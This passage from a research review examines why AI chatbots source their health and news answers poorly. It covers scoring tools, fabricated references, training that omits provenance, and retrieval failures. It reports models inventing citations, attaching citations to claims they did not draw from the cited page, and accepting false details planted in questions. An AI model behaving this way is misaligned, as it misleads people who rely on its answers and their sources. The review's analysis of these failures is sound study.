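DISCERN is also a poor fit for single answers. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2026 study of knee pain, acknowledges that scoring one answer at a time departs from the tool's usual use. A leaflet about postpartum depression can reasonably cover several treatments, but an answer to "What is postpartum depression?" may have no reason to mention them. Aljaafari and colleagues left out the treatment items because most of their questions weren't about treatment. Where those items are kept, the mismatch lowers their scores and makes the source items look better by comparison.

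Human-written pages also score poorly on the source items. *Quality and reliability of clear aligner information on Brazilian orthodontists' websites* (2026) rated 113 sites and found averages of 1.1 for stating sources, 1.2 for the date and 1.4 for additional sources. The item on the consequences of having no treatment scored even lower, at 1.0, and the item on the risks of treatment scored 1.1, the same as stating sources.

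*Quality and readability of online patient education materials for trigeminal Neuralgia* (2026) reports similar results for web pages about this facial pain condition. Of 22 pages, 13 scored 2 or less for making their sources clear. More pages scored that low for covering effects on quality of life (17) and what happens without treatment (19). These scores aren't directly comparable with the chatbots', because the raters and topics differ. But they suggest that the source items require more than health information for the public usually provides, so a chatbot can score low on them and still be no worse than an ordinary website.

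### Search switched off and sources not requested

Test conditions can also lower the scores. In *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query*, Sönmez, Yetkin and colleagues (2026) asked ten chatbots one question about a rare neurological disease, with all web search features turned off. Seven neurologists then rated how well the answers showed their sources, using a percentage scale called the Web Resource Rating. Grok 3 had the highest median score, 32.1%, while Copilot's median was 3.6%.

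The researchers also found that chatbots designed for conversation scored higher for openness about their sources than those designed for search, with a median of 26.8% against 19.6%. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the search products were tested without the feature that normally supplies their links. Asking one question once is also too little to rank ten products reliably.

Researchers who leave a chatbot's settings alone often don't ask for sources. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues typed in only plain questions, such as "What is gestational diabetes?" Chatbots often answer such questions from their training, without looking anything up. The near-zero JAMA scores therefore show how little sourcing a patient gets by asking a plain question, but not what sources the same chatbot could provide if asked for them.

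Asking a chatbot for its sources doesn't always solve the problem. When a chatbot gave none, Yau and colleagues asked it to list everything it had referenced, and sources still got the top mark only 10% of the time. Most of those chatbots were probably answering from their weights, so a later request could at best produce references from memory. A fairer test of today's products would turn search on and ask for sources in the original question. Some answers would probably still lack sources, as they did when Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way.

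### Deleting the source items

Some researchers have dealt with the poor fit by removing the source items. Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, dropped items 4, 5 and 7 on the grounds that chatbots don't routinely provide references. The five remaining reliability items averaged 4.7 out of 5 across ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI, and the researchers concluded that chatbots produce high-quality material for patients.

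In the kidney study, leaving out reliability items 4, 5 and 7 raises both chatbots' average scores, even though their answers are the same. ChatGPT-5 averages 4.04 across all eight items (a total of 32.3) and 4.40 across the other five (a total of 22.0). Claude's average rises from 4.01 to 4.30.

The effect could be much larger where raters are strict about sources. If the chatbots in the chemotherapy study had scored 1 on each deleted item, their reliability average would have been 3.3 instead of 4.7:

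*(5 × 4.7 + 3 × 1) ÷ 8 = 3.3*

The score would have been 4.2 with ChatGPT-5's marks from the kidney study in place of the 1s. Nobody can tell from the published score which figure is closer. The reason for the deletion is also poor, because item 4 is supposed to detect a chatbot's failure to give references.

Deleting the items that depend on sources can also favour one type of chatbot over another. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, put 108 questions about heart failure to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot in August 2025. They excluded these items, leaving 12 of DISCERN's 16. ChatGPT and DeepSeek answered without web search, while Perplexity and Copilot searched as usual. Perplexity scored lowest in all three groups of questions, averaging 2.82 on basic knowledge compared with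 DeepSeek's 3.73.

This version of DISCERN left out the three items on sources, so Perplexity could earn no credit for its links. If those items were restored, and Perplexity got full marks on them while DeepSeek got the minimum, Perplexity would overtake DeepSeek on basic knowledge, with an average of 3.26 to 3.18, and in the other two groups as well. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether sources count, although this is the most extreme case possible and DeepSeek would probably stay ahead in a realistic one.

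Better marks for sources wouldn't make Perplexity's answers more accurate. Qin and colleagues separately checked every answer against heart failure guidelines and other clinical evidence. They found that 14.8% of Perplexity's answers contained at least one clinically meaningful statement that was wrong, unsupported or misleading, compared with 5.6% of DeepSeek's.

Other versions of DISCERN give sources more weight. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* (2026) used a five-item version that kept questions on the reliability of sources and on how current the information was, so two-fifths of the score depended on them. *Integrating large language models into clinical pharmacy education* (2025) kept the item on sources but reworded it for chatbot answers. Imagine an answer that scores 1 on every source item and 5 on everything else. Its average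 would depend heavily on the version:

| Version of DISCERN | Source items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 15 | 3 of 15 | 4.2 |
| Reliability items only | 3 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Five-item version | 2 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Items 1 to 15 without the source items | 0 of 12 | 5.0 |

Two studies can both report "a DISCERN score" but measure quite different things. Even when a study keeps the items on sources, a good total can hide a very low score on them. In the migraine study, DeepSeek averaged 1.27 on making its sources clear, but all 25 of its answers still ranked as "good" because it averaged about 4.7 on the other seven items.

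The raters' overall impressions may also hide the problem. On item 16, the overall rating, the kidney specialists gave ChatGPT-5 a 4.4. Its first 15 items averaged 4.17, or 4.35 without the items on sources. Claude's overall rating of 4.3 was also closer to its average without those items. The specialists seem to have given sources little weight when judging the answers as a whole, but with only two raters, this evidence is weak.

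### What the raters were counting

ChatGPT-5 scored 3.8 out of 5 for making its sources clear (item 4) in the kidney study, but almost nothing on the JAMA criteria in the two pregnancy studies. According to the same kidney study, neither chatbot cites primary literature. It is hard to see how an answer without citations could score so high on item 4.

The scoring methods account for some of the difference. DISCERN allows partial credit, so a rater might give a 3 or 4 to an answer that mentions "kidney guidelines" without saying which ones. Each JAMA criterion is worth one point or nothing, so the same mention would probably earn nothing.

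The kidney specialists also seem to have marked more generously overall. They gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.2 per item, whereas Yang and colleagues' obstetricians gave it a DISCERN total of 44.35, which is 3 or less per item. The gap could also reflect the questions, which differed between the studies and, in the obstetricians' case, often weren't about treatment. But if every mark in the kidney study is high, its 3.8 for sources is better compared with its marks for other items than taken as a sign that the sourcing was good.

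In June 2026, Zuo, Zuo and colleagues asked five chatbots 65 questions about brain injuries, without requesting sources (*Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, 2026). The median JAMA score was 3 out of 4 for Copilot and 2 for ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. These models were newer than those in the pregnancy studies and may have searched the web more often.

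More references could explain one of those points, and perhaps a second if the references were dated. Copilot's third point is harder to explain, since the answers were anonymous and the researchers had removed timestamps. Perhaps the raters counted a medical disclaimer as a disclosure, although the JAMA criteria use that term only for ownership and sponsorship. The same raters were generous on DISCERN, with medians between 64.4 and 66.8 out of 80.

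Zuo and colleagues trained their five raters with a scoring manual and found high agreement, and the two obstetricians in each pregnancy study agreed perfectly on the JAMA totals. Each team evidently applied its own rules consistently, but the teams may have used different rules. Without examples of what earned a point, readers can't safely compare their scores.

The labels for source items also vary. DISCERN counts sources as part of reliability, Yang and colleagues describe low JAMA scores as poor transparency, and Sönmez and colleagues use the term "citation transparency". None of these health studies groups the source items under explainability. In these studies, a low transparency score usually means that references, dates or disclosures are missing.

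### How much of the gap the scales explain

The scales probably exaggerate the gap between source items and other items, but don't create it. In the kidney study, ChatGPT-5 averaged 3.43 on the three source items and 4.40 on the other five reliability items, a gap of 0.97. Item 5, on the date, is the least suited to chatbots. Without it, the source average rises to 3.70 and the gap narrows to 0.70, so this item accounts for a little over a quarter of the gap.

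The remaining two items are easier to defend because a chatbot can say which sources it used and suggest further reading, and some do. In the migraine study, the same neurologists gave Grok 3.77 on item 4 and gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini between 1.27 and 1.63. Grok's higher score suggests that a chatbot can satisfy the item. The four chatbots' accuracy scores didn't differ significantly, so the neurologists weren't just rewarding better medical content.

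The doctors who used their own scoring sheet and the journalists who used news criteria also found serious problems with sourcing, though the first result is old and Gemini accounts for much of the second. These findings, together with the differences between chatbots, make it unlikely that unsuitable questionnaires are the main reason for low marks.

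## The view that models learn facts without learning where they came from

If unsuitable questionnaires aren't the main problem, much of the weakness must lie in the chatbots. One explanation is that a model learns facts from its training documents without learning which document each fact came from.

### What next-word prediction leaves out

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then computes a loss:

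*Loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)*

A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text.

When many pages give the caffeine limit for pregnancy, training on each one pushes the same weights towards predicting "200mg" after similar words. The adjustments add up, and the software doesn't record which page caused which. A page's web address is often not part of the text the model has to predict, so learning the address wouldn't reduce its prediction error.

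*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each page's address in front of its text during training sped up learning, and that adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer the output. But as Huang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Cite Pretrain* (2025), this didn't teach the model to cite, probably because it learned to go from an address to a text, whereas citing means going from a claim back to its source.

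References are text, so models learn them too. They learn the format easily because the same sequence of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers recurs constantly. The details of any one reference appear only where somebody has cited that work. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and got a perfectly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Some of the authors' names, part of the title and the journal came from different real publications.

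Each detail in a reference is another chance for error. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting a paper's title right, 90% for the first author, 70% for the journal, 60% for the year, and 50% each for the volume and pages. If these chances were independent, the whole reference would be right only 9% of the time.

Niimi also had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references without searching. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to real papers but had wrong details, and 17 matched no paper. References to more heavily cited papers were more accurate. Titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts, while co-authors and journals began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Above roughly 1,250 citations, GPT-4.1 could reproduce whole references almost word for word.

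The year was an exception and had no link to how often others had cited the paper. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was popular. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it asked for "recent" papers and gave 2023 in its sample entry. All four faulty references that Niimi examines in detail are dated 2023, but none of the real papers came out that year.

### Why rare facts force errors

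A paper's page numbers are an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about the paper reveals them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that such facts lead to errors even if all the training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

Their proof relies on a link between writing true statements and recognising them. Anyone could use a model to sort true statements from false ones by checking which ones it assigns a high probability. If the training data gives no basis for sorting them, the model can't reliably write only the true ones. Roughly, its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when sorting.

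To estimate how many facts the data leaves open, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The singleton rate is this share for facts in the training data, and it sets a minimum for errors:

*Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

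If training data contains 100 million statements of a paper's starting page, and 20 million of them are about papers that appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%. With 1,000 possible wrong pages for each paper, the next two terms subtract 0.2 and about 1.5 percentage points. A well-calibrated model would then get at least 18% of questions about starting pages wrong, if people asked about papers in the same proportions as the training data.

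A paper about an app for a little-known disorder might be cited by only two others. If the training data includes neither of them, the model may have no information about the paper's page numbers. It can still write a convincing reference from the field's common surnames, usual journals and typical title wording. The bound is an average, so it can't show that the reference to this particular paper will be wrong. Papers that appear once in the training data matter mainly because their number indicates how many others don't appear at all.

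The bound also applies only to base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing after further training partly because of how developers grade them. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right journal:

| Points for a right and a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
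|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 and −9 | −6.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under this rule, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

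This is a good explanation of why a model might invent a reference instead of admitting that it has none. How often a chatbot declines also depends on what its developer wants from the product. The ten tests cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they show a general incentive to guess but not how much that incentive affects citations.

### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

If the argument is right, chatbots should invent more references on topics that people write about less. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three disorders, a general one and a specialised one on digital treatments. They chose depression as the most familiar disorder, binge eating disorder as less familiar, and body dysmorphic disorder, a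 preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, as the least familiar.

The researchers looked for all 176 references in databases and on publishers' websites:

| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both reviews | Real and free of errors, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 68 (60%) |
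| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

Overall, 20% of the references were invented, and 56% either were invented or contained an error. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as "nearly two-thirds", which is too high.) Most of the invented references came with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. Of these 33 DOIs, 21 worked but led to unrelated papers, so a working link did not prove that the reference was real.

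The results partly fit the argument. GPT-4o invented a far smaller share of its references for depression than for the other two disorders, which had about the same share. Specialisation made no clear difference overall, and for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review had a lower rate of invented references. The last column fits the argument better, since the share of error-free references falls with each step down in familiarity. With only one review per prompt, chance could account for some of these differences. Linardon and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o could search the web, so it may not have relied on memory alone.

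A larger study gives stronger evidence. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Thirty-seven of the models tended to score higher on topics with more published work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications in the index they used.

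Larger models also did better. Model size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores across the 16 models of known size. In the fitted curve, making a model ten times larger helped about three times as much as having ten times as many publications on the topic. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

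Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but his co-authors tested it against human ratings and found 94.4% agreement. A bigger difficulty is that a topic with few publications also has fewer correct references that a model could give. The citation counts help address this. The typical paper that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the much larger 405B version. This suggests that larger models can recall papers that appear less often in their training data.

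The same results count against the strongest version of the view, that models learn nothing about sources. GPT-4.1 correctly reproduced the reference for a famous image recognition paper, including all 12 authors. But it could have learned that reference from the thousands of papers that cite it, even if the paper itself was not in its training data. Recalling a reference is therefore different from knowing which document a fact came from.

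Training to predict the next word also can't fully explain the weakness, because models trained in similar ways differ greatly in how accurately they cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) suggests two possible reasons for the difference: how much academic literature the training data contains, and whether later training encourages a model to be helpful or cautious.

### Teaching a model its sources

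Researchers have tried to teach models where facts came from, which ordinary training leaves out. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 100,000 short documents about fictional people, each with its own code made from the surnames in it. They then trained the model on questions whose answers included the right code. These questions covered only half of the documents, and the main test used the other half.

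Placing the code once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly. With the code at the end, the model learned to produce it after a whole document, but a question usually concerns a single fact. Repeating the code after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered a test question correctly, its first choice of code was right 47.3% of the time.

Repeating the codes added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Khalifa and colleagues limited this damage by putting the code only at the end of each document and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the code, but this made answers longer. They also needed several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. The task was easier than real citation because each fact belonged to only one document, whereas hundreds of web pages might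 give the caffeine limit.

Huang and colleagues moved on to real documents, with titles in place of codes. Their main model was Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. Simply attaching titles to the text helped little, so they used other models to write extra practice material. Some of it asked for facts from a named document, and some asked for answers with the titles of the documents that supported them. The table shows citation precision when the models answered without searching:

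| Documents | Titles attached | Extra practice added | GPT-4.1, no special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| General web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, yet none of its citations were right. The test exaggerates this gap between learning facts and learning their sources, because GPT-4.1 graded the accuracy of its own answers, and its citations counted only if they named the one paper behind each question. The 0% citation score for web pages is even weaker evidence, because a language model had made up titles for pages without good ones, and GPT-4.1 could not have learned those titles.

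The extra practice helped, but about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. In a separate test on the fictional documents, the trained model named the right title 95.2% of the time when given the full text, but 54.2% of the time when given a question and its own answer. Memorising a title is evidently easier than connecting it to a particular claim.

The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as much as the original documents. At the same ratio, a training set of 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 32 trillion more. Developers could reduce that amount by teaching only sources they consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest. After training, citing from memory takes little compute. The retrieval method that Huang and colleagues used for comparison needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question. Retrieval gave better citations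 than memory when the search worked well and worse ones when it worked poorly, and combining the two generally worked best.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and searches its training data afterwards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the largest OLMo model, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

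OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase quickly, almost as in a dictionary. It keeps the most distinctive matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of ordinary length on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

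In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found documents containing the same words. A user can open them and check the claim. But many matches are less useful. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top documents on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82.

A match also doesn't prove that the model learned a fact from the matching page. If the caffeine limit appears in the same words on hundreds of pages, OLMoTrace shows ten at random, and the model might have learned the limit from pages that worded it differently. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against treating matches as causes of an answer or as citations for it. Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in computer code broke long matches into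 short ones that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared training examples that state a fact with those that influence a model's prediction of it. TrackStar, the paper's method, estimates which examples affected a prediction. It was better than earlier methods of its kind at finding influential examples, but ordinary text search was still better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some influential examples didn't state the fact.

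### Answers written from retrieved pages

Poor memory for sources matters less when the system retrieves pages, because the model has the text and its address in its input. Abbas and colleagues tested how often models still answer from memory by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, the answer must have come from its weights.

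Most answers followed the passages. In one family of models, the share of answers from memory tended to rise with model size, reaching 13.3% for the largest, and it was 15.7% for a model from another family. The share also depended on how implausible the false date was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century. All six models were small by current standards, so these rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

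The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims they took from the passages. A citation therefore didn't show that the model had used the page.

The test couldn't detect a claim the model made from memory if none of the passages contained it. Such claims may account for some of the unsupported citations that Onweller and colleagues found in GPT-5.4's research reports. But learning facts without their sources doesn't explain why a model would misstate a page it has just retrieved, or why the search would return a page that lacks the answer.

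## The view that the search system supplies the wrong pages

Another explanation for weak sourcing is that the search is mostly to blame. On this view, the model may read its pages well enough, but the search supplies the wrong ones. When a chatbot searches the web, nearly all the pages it cites come from its search results, so it almost never cites a page that the search misses.

### How a page reaches the answer

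Suppose the HSE page on caffeine is the best source for the pregnant woman's question. It can drop out at any of five steps.

First, the model decides whether to search, and if it doesn't, the HSE page never comes up. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The developer's instructions explain part of such differences between models. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the instructions for GPT-5.3, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3's 140.

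Next, the model writes a query, which is rarely the user's own question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the searches behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. With GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in the quick "Instant" mode, no query they could see matched the question exactly. For the Chinese questions, about two-thirds of the runs searched only in English. A query can also leave out a condition, such as the word "pregnant" in a question about caffeine, and the search might then return the limit for adults in general. According to *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), Google's AI Overviews may send several related searches for one question, which Google's documentation calls "query fan-out".

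The search engine then ranks the pages in its index and returns the top few. In logs of real conversations, Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT received about 14 results per query and DeepSeek about 5. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. The chatbot wouldn't receive the HSE page if the index didn't include it or the engine ranked it too low.

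The search step has a large effect on which pages get cited. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) studied answers to commercial questions, mostly about home internet service. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, and its search results rarely overlapped with Google's or Bing's. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while properties of the pages, such as wording and layout, explained 2.8%.

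The model may then see only part of a page. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes each result from its search tool as a title, a web address and a snippet of content. A snippet could contain the HSE's 200mg limit but leave out the line saying one cup of filtered coffee reaches it. Jiang and colleagues found that 16.9% of the snippets GPT-5.5 cited had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those it didn't cite. Longer snippets may be more useful to the model, but the difference could also come from the type of page or its rank.

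Finally, the model writes the answer and cites a few of the pages. Jiang and colleagues counted these averages per answer:

| ChatGPT version | Queries | Pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

A chatbot could take the 200mg figure from the HSE page without citing the page. Display settings also affect whether readers can match claims to sources. OpenAI marks the part of the answer where the model used each source. xAI, which makes Grok, lets developers turn off inline links, which leaves a list of sources found during the search that doesn't show which claim each one goes with.

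A model can search again if the first results fall short. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI's *Web search* recommends a reasoning model, which can refine its searches as it reads. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in more than one round in 71.3% of its answers. Its later queries were narrower, with 54.7% limited to a particular website, compared with 25.1% of first-round queries. They didn't test whether the extra rounds led to better citations.

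### Six chatbots and the day's news

The best case for blaming the search system comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over 14 days in February 2026, they created 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions from same-day articles by six BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and six chatbots answered all of them with web search on.

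| Chatbot | Correct, all services | Correct, Hindi | Answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 86.2% |

The events happened after the models' training, so without search the models could rely only on background knowledge and guesswork. When the researchers repeated the questions from the US and Canada service with search off, accuracy was between 51% and 61%, compared with 89% to 97% with search. The range with search excludes GPT-4o mini, which scored 74.3%. Random guessing would score 20%.

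Three language models then sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types by majority vote. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant or too little. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Together, these two types made up 71.5% of the errors, while only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck and that chatbots almost always extract the right answer once they have the right source.

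All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 141 errors, each judge chose a different type, and a preset order of priority settled those. Even if all 141 had wrongly ended up in the two retrieval types, those types would still account for 62% of the errors, so the main result doesn't depend on how the disagreements were settled.

A more serious problem is that errors classed as retrieval failures can be the model's fault, since the model writes the queries and chooses among the results, as Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper reproduces 11 wrong answers as examples of retrieval and grounding failures, and in at least three of them the chatbot had already found the right figure. Asked about the budget of a Canadian television series, Claude found two pages that put it at less than C$5 million per episode, as the BBC did. It instead chose C$3.6 million, from a page that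 gave the budget as "$3.6 million", the BBC's figure in US dollars. Gemini 3 Pro found the BBC's figure of $240 billion for US tariff revenue but chose $320 billion. These examples are illustrations, so they can't show how common such errors are, but a better search engine wouldn't have prevented them.

The study also measured whether answers were correct, which is different from whether their citations supported them. Grok 4 used Wikipedia's viewing figures to calculate that *Dawson's Creek* averaged 4.95 million viewers, and lost the point because the BBC had said about six million. A reader could have followed Grok's citations and checked the calculation. GPT-5 cited sources in almost every answer but came fifth for accuracy, and the study found no clear relationship across the six chatbots between citing often and being right.

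### Hindi questions and English pages

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. The most cited Hindi news outlet, Aaj Tak, had 2.2%.

In one example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10–12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the search, which found English pages with different details.

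English sources can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also relied on them in languages where they did well. English Wikipedia and the Guardian together made up 5.4% of citations for Russian questions, more than twice the share of the leading Russian outlet, yet the chatbots answered 89.9% of those questions correctly. BBC Hindi also published more stories about local news, transport and education, topics the chatbots did worse on in every language. The accuracy gap narrowed but didn't close when the researchers compared stories on the same topic. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search towards English pages.

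The chatbots' queries may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often searched only in English for Chinese questions. If the same happens with Hindi questions, improving the index of Hindi pages would help less than making the model search in Hindi.

### What the news test leaves open

The BBC is prominent on the web, so smaller outlets would probably be harder to find. But it also restricts crawlers, which makes its pages harder for some chatbots to reach. Suzgun and colleagues did not have human readers answer the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, also wrote the questions. The researchers think this had little effect, but it makes the model's lead of less than a point over Grok 4 meaningless. The results also cover only two weeks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

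Multiple-choice options made the task easier. On one later day, the researchers also had the chatbots answer without options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

Small mistakes in a question reduced accuracy far more. The researchers asked each of four chatbots 100 questions that got one detail of a real news story wrong, such as who had said something. Grok 4 answered 70% correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude noticed 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The search systems were the same as in the main test, so good retrieval on accurate questions doesn't guarantee good retrieval on questions containing mistakes, which people often ask.

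### Pages read but not credited

A search can also find a good page that the answer then fails to credit. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss, Yang and colleagues examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same question. They measured the "attribution gap", which is the number of relevant pages in a model's search log minus the number the model cited.

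| Model family | Median pages read | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

GPT-4o's apparently perfect record probably comes from incomplete logs. About 7% of the pages it cited weren't in them, which suggests that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the pages the model cited.

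Each extra page a model read added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations on identical questions. The lowest and highest figures both came from versions of Perplexity's Sonar. Strauss and colleagues reasonably conclude that crediting sources depends more on how developers design the system than on any technical limit.

However, the gap between the pages a chatbot reads and the pages it cites is a poor measure of bad sourcing. A chatbot that reads ten pages giving the same caffeine limit doesn't need to cite all ten. Strauss and colleagues also assumed that every page in a log was relevant, and they didn't test whether the cited pages supported the claims.

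Amani and colleagues came closer to the real problem by checking individual claims. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by an uncited page in the search results but not by any cited page. The model may have known some of these facts already, so a match doesn't prove that it used the page. Even so, better retrieval wouldn't fix these cases, because the search had already supplied a page that the answer could have cited.

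How often a chatbot credits its sources can also change quickly. In Chen and Koudas's data from the summer of 2026, Gemini cited about ten pages per answer, and 15.6% of its answers had no citation, compared with 95.8% of Perplexity's. This is almost the reverse of the 2025 result. The questions and model versions were different, and differences in how the studies counted citations may explain part of the reversal. Strauss and colleagues accepted numbered references that matched the search log, whereas Chen and Koudas counted only web addresses linked in the answer.

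### Blocks and licences

Some pages are missing because their publishers don't want chatbots to use them. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to state which pages crawlers may collect, or it can sell access through a licence.

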